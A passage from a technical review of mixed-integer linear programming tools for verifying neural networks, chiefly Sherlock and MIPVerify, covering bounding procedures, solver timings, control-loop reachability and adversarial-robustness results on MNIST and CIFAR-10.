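| N2 | 1 | 500 | 7.8 s | 12.6 s | 2 s | 2.9 s |
| N3 | 1 | 500 | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| N4 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 min 52 s | 3 min 52 s | 1 min 20 s | 35.6 s |
| N5 | 7 | 425 | 4 s | 6.1 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
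| N6 | 4 | 762 | 3 min 47 s | 4 min 41 s | 37.8 s | 56.4 s |
| N7 | 7 | 731 | 3.7 s | 7.7 s | 3.9 s | 3.1 s |
| N8 | 8 | 478 | 6.5 s | 40.8 s | 3.6 s | 3.3 s |
| N9 | 8 | 778 | 18.3 s | 1 min 11 s | 12.5 s | 4.3 s |
| N10 | 26 | 2,340 | 50 min | 1 h 26 min | 17 min | 19 min |
| N11 | 9 | 1,527 | 5 min 44 s | 55 min | 56.4 s | 2 min 11 s |
| N12 | 14 | 2,292 | 24 min | 3 h 46 min | 8 min | 1 h 1 min |
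| N13 | 19 | 3,057 | 4 h 10 min | 61 h 8 min | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min |
| N14 | 24 | 3,822 | 72 h 39 min | 111 h 35 min | 5 h 57 min | timeout |
| N15 | 127 | 6,845 | 2 min 51 s | timeout | 3 min 27 s | timeout |

These are all CPU times, summed over all cores, so the 23-core columns do not show how long a user had to wait. On N14, Sherlock used 72 hours and 39 minutes of CPU time on 23 cores, which means the run took a little over three hours if every core was busy throughout. The single-core run took about six hours, so the 22 additional cores cut the wait by less than half.

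The single-core times show the effect of local search most clearly, because parallel solvers often explore branches that a single core would have skipped. Plain Gurobi was faster than Sherlock on eight of the ten networks with up to 1,000 neurons. Sherlock took more than twice as long as Gurobi on N4 and almost three times as long on N9. These problems were easy enough for Gurobi that Sherlock's extra steps mostly added work, though the differences were a matter of seconds.

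Sherlock was faster than plain Gurobi on all six larger networks. The gain on N10 was only about 10%, and Sherlock explored more subproblems there, 24,000 against 19,000. On N13 it was more than 13 times as fast and explored 15,000 subproblems, compared with 150,000 for plain Gurobi.

Sherlock solved N15, by far the largest network in the table with 6,845 neurons, without any branching, so the result does not show that it can search a network of that size. The first climb from the starting input happened to reach the global maximum, and the LP relaxation was tight enough to confirm this. The same thing happened on N7. Plain Gurobi had the same relaxation on N15 and still timed out, presumably because it did not find a good enough solution. Local search is most useful in cases like these, which depend on a tight relaxation.

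The comparison may favour Sherlock, which could stop within 0.05 of the true maximum. Dutta and colleagues do not state whether plain Gurobi was allowed the same tolerance. If Gurobi had to find the exact maximum, some of Sherlock's advantage came from solving an easier problem.

### One image of a 5

The preprint demonstrates Sherlock on an MNIST network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs, one score for each digit. Dutta and colleagues took one image that the network labels as a 5, allowed changes only to a block of 5 × 10 pixels in the top left corner, and used Sherlock to bound all ten scores over these changes. The score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4. The next highest upper bounds were 5.71 for 3 and 5.3 for 9, so the network labels the image as a 5 under every allowed change.

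This proof covers one image. The block contains 50 of the 784 pixels and lies in a corner that is normally blank in MNIST images. The preprint does not state how much each pixel could change, so the result has no perturbation radius to compare with later robustness tests. It also does not report how long the proof took, and Dutta and colleagues did not compute an adversarial error over the test set.

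Sherlock's climbing step also works on its own as an attack, stopping at the first input with a different label. It changed selected pixels in images of a 0 and a 1 that the network had classified correctly, and the network then labeled them 8 and 2. The attack needs no MILP, because running the network on the new image confirms the change of label.

Separate score ranges can prove robustness only when the correct label's range lies entirely above the others. The preprint treats a label as possible if and only if some combination of values from the ten ranges would make its score the highest, but that combination may not occur at any single input. Suppose that h1 and h2 in the network with two hidden neurons were the scores of two labels. Their ranges, [0, 2] and [0, 1], overlap, so the test would treat h2's label as possible even though h1 − h2 is never negative. Sherlock can avoid this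 problem by bounding the margin between two scores, computed by an added final layer.

### From one output range to a control loop

When a neural network controls a machine, its output is a command, so an engineer can compare the output range with the machine's limits. In the preprint, a network with 500 hidden neurons controls a system with three state variables. Sherlock showed that when each variable is between −0.5 and 0.5, the command always lies between −2.688 and 3.003.

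In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues use Sherlock to follow a set of states through time, because limits on one command do not show where the system ends up after many. They represent the machine, or plant, by one network and its controller by another, and connect the two so that a single pass computes the next state. Starting from a polyhedron of possible states, Sherlock finds the highest and lowest values of several fixed linear expressions, such as the individual state variables, one step later. These limits define a new polyhedron that contains every state the system can be in at that step, and the procedure repeats. If the polyhedra eventually lie inside a target set, every trajectory reaches the target.

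Each polyhedron may include states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from these too. The error in the bounds can exceed the limit that Dutta and colleagues claim, which is i times the tolerance after i steps. For example, if each step multiplies the state by 10, it also multiplies the error from the previous step by 10. Their other technique avoids some of the error by connecting several steps into one deep network and bounding the state only at the end. This eliminates the intermediate polyhedra but gives the solver a larger MILP.

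They tested seven systems with two to four state variables and proved that each reaches a target set around the origin and stays there. Computing the reachable states took between 7.5 seconds and 63 minutes, and proving that the system stays in the target set took between 2.8 seconds and 112 minutes. The same system took the longest in both tasks, and for it they connected 5 steps in the first and 16 in the second. The plant in these proofs is a network trained on simulated data, so the proofs apply to the original equations only as far as the network matches them.

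Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, closed this gap by working directly with the differential equations. The obvious method failed on all of their benchmarks. It alternates between Flow*, which bounds the solutions of differential equations, and Sherlock, which computes the range of the controller's commands. On a model of a rotating mass with a 300-neuron controller, the bounds became too wide to continue after two control steps.

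A range doesn't capture how the command depends on the state. Suppose a state x lies in [−1, 1], the controller outputs −x, and the next state is the sum of the two. The next state is always 0, but using only the command's range, [−1, 1], gives bounds of [−2, 2], twice as wide as the bounds on x.

Dutta and colleagues therefore replace the controller with a polynomial plus an error interval that is valid on the current set of states. They fit the polynomial to sampled outputs of the network and approximate it by linear pieces with a known maximum error. Local search and a MILP then bound the difference between the network and these pieces. Adding the two errors gives an interval around the polynomial guaranteed to contain the network's output, and Flow* can use the polynomial to track how the command depends on the state.

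With this method, the analysis of the rotating mass continued past 20 control steps. Nine of the ten benchmarks in the results table took less than a minute each, and the tenth took 18 minutes, almost all of it in Flow*. The method still has trouble with large sets of starting states, where a low-degree polynomial fits the network poorly, and with systems whose trajectories spread apart before they converge.

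A failed proof can also help train the controller. *Demo Abstract* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop that searches for an actual trajectory violating the specification, since the computed bounds alone can raise false alarms. The loop adds any such trajectory to the training data, retrains the controller and verifies it again, until it either verifies a controller or fails to train one.

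In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan used a MILP to choose insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, a device that adjusts insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. They trained small networks to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of glucose and insulin readings. One network predicts the mean, and others give low and high estimates. Because insulin is an input to these networks, the solver can treat the next doses as unknowns. It looks for doses that bring the mean close to a target while keeping the low estimate above the threshold for dangerously low glucose and the high estimate below an upper limit.

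Over 2,580 simulations, glucose was in the normal range about 73% of the time, and dangerously low glucose occurred at a rate of 2%. The tests represented the patient with either a physiological simulator or another neural network trained on the same data. The constraints apply to the networks' predictions, so they limit the risk to a patient only to the extent that those predictions are accurate.

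## MIPVerify: tightening bounds before solving, 2017 to 2019

MIPVerify saves time by shrinking the MILP before Gurobi solves it, whereas Sherlock gives Gurobi good solutions during the search so that it can abandon branches. MIPVerify computes new pre-activation bounds for every image, which leaves fewer neurons unstable, and removes the wrong labels whose scores cannot be the highest.

The preprint appeared in November 2017. Dutta and colleagues cite it under an earlier title, *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, with Tjeng and Tedrake as its only authors. Tjeng and colleagues published the final paper in 2019 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

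### One image at a fixed radius

The network in their timing tests is a small convolutional classifier for MNIST. It has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, which makes 4,804 ReLUs in all. Kolter and Wong had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. To decide whether it is robust at that radius, Tjeng and colleagues take each test image through five steps:

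1. Restrict the input. Each pixel may change by at most 0.1 and must stay between 0 and 1. A grey pixel of 0.5 can therefore take any value in [0.4, 0.6], but a black pixel of 0 only values in [0, 0.1].
2. Compute bounds for every neuron over this region, layer by layer.
3. Write each stable neuron as a linear equation and give 0/1 variables only to the unstable ones.
4. Compute bounds for the ten scores and drop every wrong label that cannot have the highest score.
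5. Have Gurobi search the region for an input at which one of the remaining wrong labels scores higher than the correct one.

Gurobi has a time limit of 1,200 seconds per image, but for this network, little work remains by the fifth step. On average, 3,130 neurons are always inactive, 1,553 are always active, and 121 (2.5%) are unstable. The fourth step removes an average of 6.57 of the nine wrong labels. For more than 95% of the images, Gurobi then reaches an answer without branching on any 0/1 variable.

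The same steps work for larger architectures. Convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections of residual networks and, after training, batch normalisation are all linear, so they need no 0/1 variables. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, needs the same encoding as the highest wrong score, described below.

### Three procedures for bounding a neuron

Tjeng and colleagues call the second step presolve, although it is separate from Gurobi's simplifications of the same name. They describe three procedures for it, which differ in how much of the network they take into account.

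Interval arithmetic computes a layer's bounds from only the previous layer's bounds, which takes just a few matrix operations. Its bounds are exact in the first hidden layer because the pixels vary independently, so MIPVerify uses no other method there. That layer contains 3,136 of the 4,804 ReLUs in the convolutional network.

The LP procedure includes every layer from the input up to the neuron but lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values. It solves one linear program to maximise z and another to minimise it. The resulting bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds because the linear programs account for dependencies between neurons.

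The full MILP procedure solves the same two problems with whole-number variables, as Fischetti and Jo did. In their experiments, Tjeng and colleagues computed all bounds with interval arithmetic or LPs instead of this slower procedure.

The third hidden neuron added earlier to the small network, with y = h1 − h2 as its input, shows the difference:

| Procedure | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y | Third neuron | Highest relaxed output at y = 0 |
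|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 | 2 | unstable | 2/3 |
| LP | −2/3 | 2 | unstable | 1/2 |
| Full MILP | 0 | 2 | stable, active | 0 |

Only the full MILP makes the neuron stable and saves a 0/1 variable. The LP bound still helps, because it reduces the maximum height of the relaxation's triangle from 2/3 to 1/2. With the settings in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, this neuron would have stayed unstable.

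### When a slower procedure can still help

Once a neuron is known to be stable, tighter bounds no longer improve its encoding. If its upper bound is −1, its output is 0 whether the true maximum is −1 or −50. MIPVerify therefore runs the procedures from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as the sign of z is certain. Tjeng and colleagues call this progressive bounds tightening. For each neuron, it works as follows:

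1. Compute an upper bound with the fastest procedure. If it is at most 0, stop, because the neuron is always inactive.
2. Compute a lower bound with the same procedure. If it is at least 0, stop, because the neuron is always active.
3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with the next procedure, keeping the best bounds found so far.
4. If no procedure is left, treat the neuron as unstable and use the best bounds in its encoding.

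Computing the upper bound first avoids computing a lower bound for inactive neurons. In the convolutional network, about 65% of the neurons are always inactive.

For the third neuron in the small example, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2], which leaves the sign open. Two linear programs narrow the interval to [−2/3, 2], but the sign remains undetermined until the second of two MILPs computes the lower bound.

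Tjeng and colleagues suggest extending the list of procedures with a method from incomplete verifiers that is slower than interval arithmetic but faster than linear programming, because any neuron that this method proves stable needs no linear program.

The code also saves time within a single solve. According to the *Core Operations* page of MIPVerify's documentation, a solve for an upper bound can stop before finding the exact maximum, once it has proved that the bound lies below a given cutoff. If a solve reaches its time limit, the tool keeps the tighter of the interval bound and the best bound proved so far. If a solve finishes with a looser bound than the interval bound, the tool reports an error, because this should be impossible in exact arithmetic.

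### Separate limits or one M

The bounds that the LP procedure finds depend on how the earlier neurons are encoded. A symmetric M, which replaces both −l and u with one constant, loosens the relaxation even if each neuron has its own M, equal to the larger of the two.

As shown earlier, setting M = 2 for h2 in the small network lowers the relaxed minimum of y from −2/3 to −1, so the linear program gives no tighter a bound than interval arithmetic.

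With this looser bound, the third neuron's input ranges over [−1, 2], which again gives M = 2. Its relaxed output at y = 0 can then reach 1, whereas with separate limits and the LP bound it could reach only 1/2. Loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next, so a symmetric M affects the bounds as well as the final search.

Separate lower and upper limits on a ReLU's input z give the tightest possible relaxation when nothing is known about z except its range. But z is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, which have their own bounds. Tjeng and colleagues point out that constraints based on those bounds could tighten the relaxation further, though their encoding does not include any.

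### The highest wrong score

The maximum of the wrong labels' scores is not linear, so it needs an encoding too. Let these scores be s₁ to sₘ, with bounds lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and let s be their maximum.

MIPVerify first looks for labels it can drop. It takes the highest of the lower bounds and removes every other label whose upper bound does not exceed it, since that label can never beat the one with the highest lower bound. Each remaining label gets a 0/1 variable aᵢ, where 1 means that this label has the highest score. The constraints are:

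- s ≥ sᵢ for every label
- s ≤ sᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ) for every label, where Uᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other labels
- the aᵢ add up to 1

For the label with aᵢ = 1, the first two constraints force s = sᵢ. For any other label, the second constraint becomes s ≤ sᵢ − lᵢ + Uᵢ. The right side is at least Uᵢ because sᵢ is never below lᵢ, so the constraint excludes nothing.

Suppose four wrong labels have scores in [3, 7], [4, 8], [1, 3.5] and [−1, 2]. The highest lower bound is 4, so the labels with upper bounds of 3.5 and 2 drop out. The second constraints for the other two are s ≤ s₁ + 5(1 − a₁) and s ≤ s₂ + 3(1 − a₂).

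The correct label's range can also rule out wrong labels. If its score is always between 7.5 and 9, the label with the range [3, 7] can never score higher. That leaves only the label with the range [4, 8], so the query needs just one linear inequality to compare that label's score with the correct label's. If no wrong label is left, the image is robust and no search is needed.

MIPVerify also tightens each label's bounds progressively, stopping once the label's upper bound is below another label's lower bound. In Sherlock's MNIST example, a proof required the correct label's range to lie entirely above the others. Overlapping ranges matter less in MIPVerify because an overlap only keeps a label in the query, and Gurobi then compares the labels' scores at the same input.

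### The smallest adversarial change

MIPVerify can also find the minimum adversarial distortion, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. The MILP is nearly the same, but its objective is to minimise this distance. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel, the tool adds one variable e, requires e ≥ x′ − x and e ≥ x − x′ for each pixel's old value x and new value x′, and minimises e. For the L1 norm, it adds one such variable per pixel and minimises their sum. The L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must handle quadratic problems. None of these three distances adds a 0/1 variable.

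An image is robust at any radius smaller than its minimum distortion, so a series of fixed-radius queries can find the minimum distortion by bisection.

A MIPVerify tutorial uses an image of a 7 and a small MNIST network. Gurobi took 45 seconds to find the smallest change that makes the network label the image a 9, which is 0.046085 per pixel. The smallest change that makes it an 8 is 0.104073 per pixel, and finding it took almost nine minutes. The image, network and search region were the same, so changing the target label alone made the query about 12 times as slow.

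The size of the region also affected the run time. With no limit on the change, runs for the 9 took 41 to 47 seconds. With a limit of 0.05, which still includes the answer, a run took 14 seconds. With a limit of 0.03, Gurobi proved in 0.6 seconds that no change within that radius turns the image into a 9. With no limit on the change but only ten seconds to solve, Gurobi narrowed the minimum only to between 0 and 0.205.

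The nearest adversarial example usually lies exactly on the border between two labels. As MIPVerify's *Single Image* notes, the target label may therefore only tie with another. A user who wants the target label to score strictly higher can require a minimum margin between the scores.

The tutorial also compares the three bounding procedures on the search for the 9, with no limit on the change:

| Bounding procedure | Total time | Main solve | Subproblems explored |
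|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 52 s | 52 s | 3,276 |
| LP | 44 s | 43 s | 2,020 |
| Full MILP | 360 s | 59 s | 2,616 |

Computing bounds with the full MILP took five minutes, and the main solve was still slower than with either of the other procedures. All three procedures left 60 unstable neurons, so the extra effort removed no additional 0/1 variables. Since this is one run per procedure on one image, the differences between the main solve times may be largely luck. But the result fits with Tjeng and colleagues' decision to stop at LPs in their experiments.

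### What each technique saves

To measure what the techniques contribute, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the robustness test on the convolutional network at radius 0.1. Such a test is called an ablation. The times are means per image on a machine with eight processors:

| Version | Bounding | Main solve | Total | Mean subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
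| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Without the restricted input region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Without asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 4,598.15 s | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

Without progressive tightening, the tool goes directly to linear programs instead of trying interval arithmetic first. This roughly doubles the total time but leaves the number of subproblems unchanged, as one would expect if interval arithmetic only skips work that could not have improved the encoding.

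Without the restricted input region, the tool computes its bounds over all possible images and adds the limit of 0.1 per pixel only afterwards. These bounds can be reused across images, as in Fischetti and Jo's method. Computing them took 3,593 seconds, which is not included in the table but is only about 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images. Reusing the bounds saves little time compared with the time added to the main solve, which takes about 700 times as long because many more neurons remain unstable.

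Replacing the separate limits with one M per neuron makes the tool about 1,300 times slower. At 4,598 seconds per image, one machine would take 532 days to process the full test set.

This last result is hard to interpret. About 97% of the time goes into bounding, which uses only interval arithmetic and linear programs. But the version that uses linear programs from the start computes its bounds in only 7.66 seconds. A larger number of linear programs therefore cannot explain the increase, and each one must also have taken far longer to solve.

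Tjeng and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the altered version also used M for stable neurons, which would have added thousands of unnecessary variables to each linear program. Their description mentions only the encoding for unstable neurons, but the MIPVerify repository has separate branches named "symmetric-bounds" and "symmetric-bounds-when-unstable", so they apparently tried more than one variant. It is unclear from the names which one produced the published figure. If stable neurons did lose their simple encoding, the factor of 1,300 overstates the benefit of separate limits.

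### How much faster than earlier MILP tools?

Tjeng and colleagues use these ablations to estimate how MIPVerify compares with four earlier approaches by Cheng and colleagues, Lomuscio and Maganti, Fischetti and Jo, and Dutta and colleagues. They expect it to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's method, which uses separate limits but not the restricted input region, and several orders of magnitude faster than the other three, which use a symmetric M. They did not run any of the four because, they write, none had publicly available code.

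This is doubtful for Sherlock. The 2018 paper by Dutta and colleagues, which Tjeng and colleagues cite, lists a GitHub repository from which the tool is "available". This conflicts with Tjeng and colleagues' stated reason for not making a direct comparison, although the repository may not have contained working code when they ran their experiments.

They also write that none of the four tools uses the restricted input region. Sherlock does use it to some extent, since it derives M from a box around the set of allowed inputs, which for a robustness query would be the small region around the image. But it loses much of the benefit by using the same M for every neuron.

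An ablated MIPVerify is therefore only a rough substitute for these tools. It may be faster than some of them, because it gives each neuron its own M and each ablation removes only one technique. Sherlock and the method of Lomuscio and Maganti use one M for the whole network and also lack progressive tightening. The ablated MIPVerify may also be slower, because it lacks both Sherlock's local search and the branching order that Cheng and colleagues give the solver.

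The ablations cover only one network, which was trained to be robust at the radius tested and in which 97.5% of the neurons are stable. Restricting the input region would save less on a network where most neurons remain unstable even within a small region.

The ablations are good evidence that per-image bounds and separate limits speed up MIPVerify on this network. But the claimed speedups over the four earlier approaches are still estimates, and MIPplanet's better results in the direct test described earlier are another reason to treat them with caution.

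### The Julia software

Tjeng and colleagues wrote MIPVerify in the programming language Julia. It builds each MILP with JuMP, a Julia package that can pass the same model to different solvers. Their main experiments used Gurobi 7.5.2, but they also ran two open-source solvers on the convolutional network at radius 0.1:

| Solver | Mean time per image | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.52 s | 0% |
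| Cbc | 18.92 s | 0.52% |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | 3.80% |

MIPVerify's bounding leaves so little to search on this network that even the slowest of the three solvers decided more than 96% of the images.

MIPVerify is still available. According to its installation page, it needs Julia 1.6 or later, and the recommended solvers are Gurobi, which requires a licence, and HiGHS, which is open source. Any other solver that JuMP supports should also work if it can handle the problem. An undated listing of the repository shows 24 releases, up to version 0.5.4. Ecosyste.ms' *MIPVerify*, an undated record in an index of open-source packages, lists an MIT licence, which allows free reuse, and 273 commits by six people.

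The software can also restrict the search to image changes in which pixels don't vary independently. One query in the MIPVerify tutorial allows only blurs, with the solver choosing the weights of a 5 × 5 filter. For large test sets, MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* describes a function that saves the result for each image and can later rerun only the ambiguous cases.

MIPVerify's default settings differ from those in the paper's robustness tests. By default, the tool searches for the closest adversarial example in the L1 norm, does not limit the perturbation size, and computes bounds with full MILPs, allowing 20 seconds for each. To follow the paper's method, a user must set a perturbation radius and choose linear programs for the bounds.

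## What MIPVerify decided on MNIST and CIFAR-10

MIPVerify's first experiments on pixel changes used ten images. Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, took one image of each digit and, for each of the other nine digits, searched for the smallest change that makes a network label the image as that digit. They measured the change in the L1 norm and did not limit its size. On a network with only 72 hidden neurons, the slowest of the 90 searches took more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours).

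For the final paper, Tjeng and colleagues checked only whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius. They ran this check on all 10,000 test images for each of eleven networks, the largest with 107,496 ReLUs, and allowed 1,200 seconds per image.

### The record for eleven networks

The networks differ in how they were trained. In adversarial training, an attack generates adversarial examples and the network learns to label them correctly. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Kolter and Wong derive this bound from a linear program (LP). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang derive it from a semidefinite program (SDP), a more general kind of optimisation problem in which the unknowns form a matrix.

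The table gives the bounds on adversarial error, with the gap between them in percentage points:

| Network | ReLUs | Training | Radius | Test error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | certified (LP) | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 0 | 3.52 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | certified (LP) | 0.2 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 0 | 7.32 s |
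| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | certified (LP) | 0.3 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 0 | 5.13 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | certified (LP) | 0.4 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 0 | 5.07 s |
| MNIST, 2 × 200 | 400 | adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 0 | 3.69 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | certified (LP) | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 0.01 | 46.33 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | certified (LP) | 0.3 | 11.16% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 0.07 | 98.79 s |
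| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 3.00 | 135.74 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 500 | 500 | certified (SDP) | 0.1 | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 16.45 | 312.43 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | certified (LP) | 2/255 | 39.14% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 0.36 | 22.41 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | certified (LP) | 8/255 | 72.93% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 0.31 | 15.23 s |

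The adversarial errors of the first five networks are exact. The four small convolutional networks among them share an architecture, but each was trained for its own radius. The rise from 4.38% to 48.98% is therefore a difference between four networks, not a measure of how one network's error changes as the radius grows.

At a radius of 0.1, MIPVerify took about ten hours on eight processors to check the full test set for the small certified network, and about as long for the 2 × 200 network. Checking the 500-neuron network would take about 36 days at its mean time per image.

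Of the 110,000 queries, 2,020 timed out. The 500-neuron network accounts for 1,645 of these, the adversarially trained convolutional network for 300, and the other nine for 75. For the large convolutional network at 0.1, only one image remained undecided.

MIPVerify timed out on 372 images that Raghunathan and colleagues' method proved robust. Counting both sets of proofs would lower the upper bound for the 500-neuron network, which had the widest gap between bounds, from 30.81% to 27.09%.

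### Why 500 ReLUs can be harder than 107,496

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to solving time. Tjeng and colleagues found two better ones, the number of unstable neurons and the number of wrong labels that the bounds alone rule out. Both are means per image here:

| Network | Radius | Unstable ReLUs | Share of all ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out, of 9 | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
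| MNIST, 2 × 200 | 0.1 | 55 | 13.8% | 4.77 | 87 | 3.69 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 121 | 2.5% | 6.57 | 2 | 3.52 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 546 | 11.4% | 3.14 | 750 | 135.74 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.1 | 312 | 0.6% | 6.87 | 8 | 46.33 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 298 | 59.5% | 0.00 | 4,641 | 312.43 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 1,906 | 1.8% | 6.94 | 41 | 15.23 s |

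The two small convolutional networks allow the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture, dataset and radius. The adversarially trained network has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as the certified one and takes 39 times as long to verify. Tjeng and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude, which overstates a factor of 39. Because of timeouts, the results don't show which network is more robust. The certified network fails on exactly 438 images and the adversarially trained one on at least 421, so the adversarially trained network is more robust only if at most 16 of its 300 undecided images have a counterexample.

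The residual network is faster to verify than the 500-neuron network even though it has six times as many unstable neurons. Its bounds rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels, so Gurobi usually has to consider only two, whereas the 500-neuron network's bounds rule out none. The large convolutional network at 0.1 has about as many unstable neurons as the 500-neuron network, but Gurobi explores an average of 8 subproblems for it, compared with 4,641 for the 500-neuron network.

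Ruling out labels does not fully explain the short solve times either. The small convolutional network at radius 0.4 still has more than six of the nine incorrect labels left to check, yet it takes only five seconds per image, with 173 unstable neurons. Bounds tight enough to rule out labels probably also make the relaxation nearly exact, and both effects would help the solver.

The residual network's mean time may also be low partly because the network makes many errors. It misclassifies 7,293 of the 10,000 test images without any perturbation, and these need no search. If the mean includes them, a typical search takes longer than 15 seconds. The 31 timeouts are 0.31% of all images but 1.1% of the images the network labels correctly.

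For nine of the eleven networks, Gurobi decided at least half of the images without branching on any 0/1 variable. The exceptions were the 500-neuron network, with a median of 39 subproblems, and the small convolutional network at 0.4, with a median of 1. A few hard images accounted for most of the branching. For the large convolutional network at 0.3, for example, the median was 0 subproblems and the maximum was 185,500.

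Robust training tends to produce stable neurons because the network's output must change little within the region around each image. Certified training with linear programs encourages this more directly, because unstable neurons make its bound loose. The effect can be specific to the training radius. When Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius for the small certified network trained at 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply just past 0.102. The 2 × 200 and 500-neuron networks showed no such jump.

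### Removing small weights

Each subproblem also seems to take longer for the 500-neuron network. Within the time limit, Gurobi never explored more than 29,887 subproblems for any image on that network, while on the 2 × 200 network it finished an image that needed 103,481.

Many of the 500-neuron network's weights are close to zero. Such weights enlarge the linear programs, and a wide range of coefficients can cause numerical trouble. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, scaled up the rest so that the sum of their absolute values stayed the same, and ran the test again without retraining:

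| Removed, hidden layer | Removed, output layer | Test error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% | 25.25% | 196.0 s | 10.65% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% | 18.26% | 69.7 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% | 18.76% | 22.2 s | 0.79% |

Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights lowers the upper bound by more than 12 points and raises the test error by only 0.04. The proofs apply only to the pruned network, but someone who needs a guarantee can use that network instead of the original. At 90%, the network itself appears to get worse, because its lower bound climbs to 17.97%, close to the upper bound for the version with 80% removed.

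### What attacks and certificates missed

Before MIPVerify, the best lower bounds for these networks came from projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts at a random point in the region, repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the loss, and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. MIPVerify found a counterexample for every image on which PGD had found one, and for some other images.

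The exact results make it possible to count PGD's misses on the small certified networks. The counts below leave out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation:

| Radius | Vulnerable images | Found by PGD | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 (43%) |

At 0.4, someone relying on PGD would have put the adversarial error at 39.22%, almost ten points too low.

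PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the region. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD has to start at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and few such points exist if the adversarial examples are all near the edge. They warn that a network could look robust to PGD because its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius. Their analysis of these failures used one random start per image, and more starts would probably have found some of the examples that PGD missed.

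Earlier upper bounds came from incomplete verifiers and were often far too high. For the large convolutional network at 0.3, the previous bound was 41.98% and MIPVerify's was 24.19%. The older method had therefore failed to verify at least 1,779 images that were robust, even though the network had been trained to optimise for that method.

The improvement does not depend entirely on Gurobi. With the open-source solver Cbc, MIPVerify bounded the small certified network's adversarial error between 4.30% and 4.82% for perturbations of up to 0.1. PGD had given a lower bound of 4.11%, and the earlier certificate an upper bound of 5.82%. With GLPK, MIPVerify's range was 3.50% to 7.30%, which is looser than those earlier bounds at both ends.

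### Exact distances on small networks

Another test measured how far incomplete verifiers fall short on networks that were not trained to suit them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, had trained MNIST networks with two and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each of 100 images, they chose a wrong label at random and compared several estimates of the smallest change to the image that would make the network output that label.

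Their method Fast-Lin replaces each unstable ReLU with two parallel lines. With bounds l and u on the neuron's input z, the output lies between

u·z/(u − l) and u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the same as in the LP relaxation, but the lower line is looser because it allows negative outputs. With these lines, a formula gives the bounds on the network's scores without a solver. Fast-Lin then searches for the largest radius at which these bounds still prove that the wrong label cannot outscore the correct one. On the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the parallel lines give a lower bound of −1 for the output, looser than the LP relaxation's −2/3.

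Measured as the largest change to any one pixel, the mean distances were:

| Method | What it gives | 2 × 20 | 3 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | proven lower bound | 0.0309 | 0.0229 |
| Full linear programs | proven lower bound | 0.0319 | 0.0246 |
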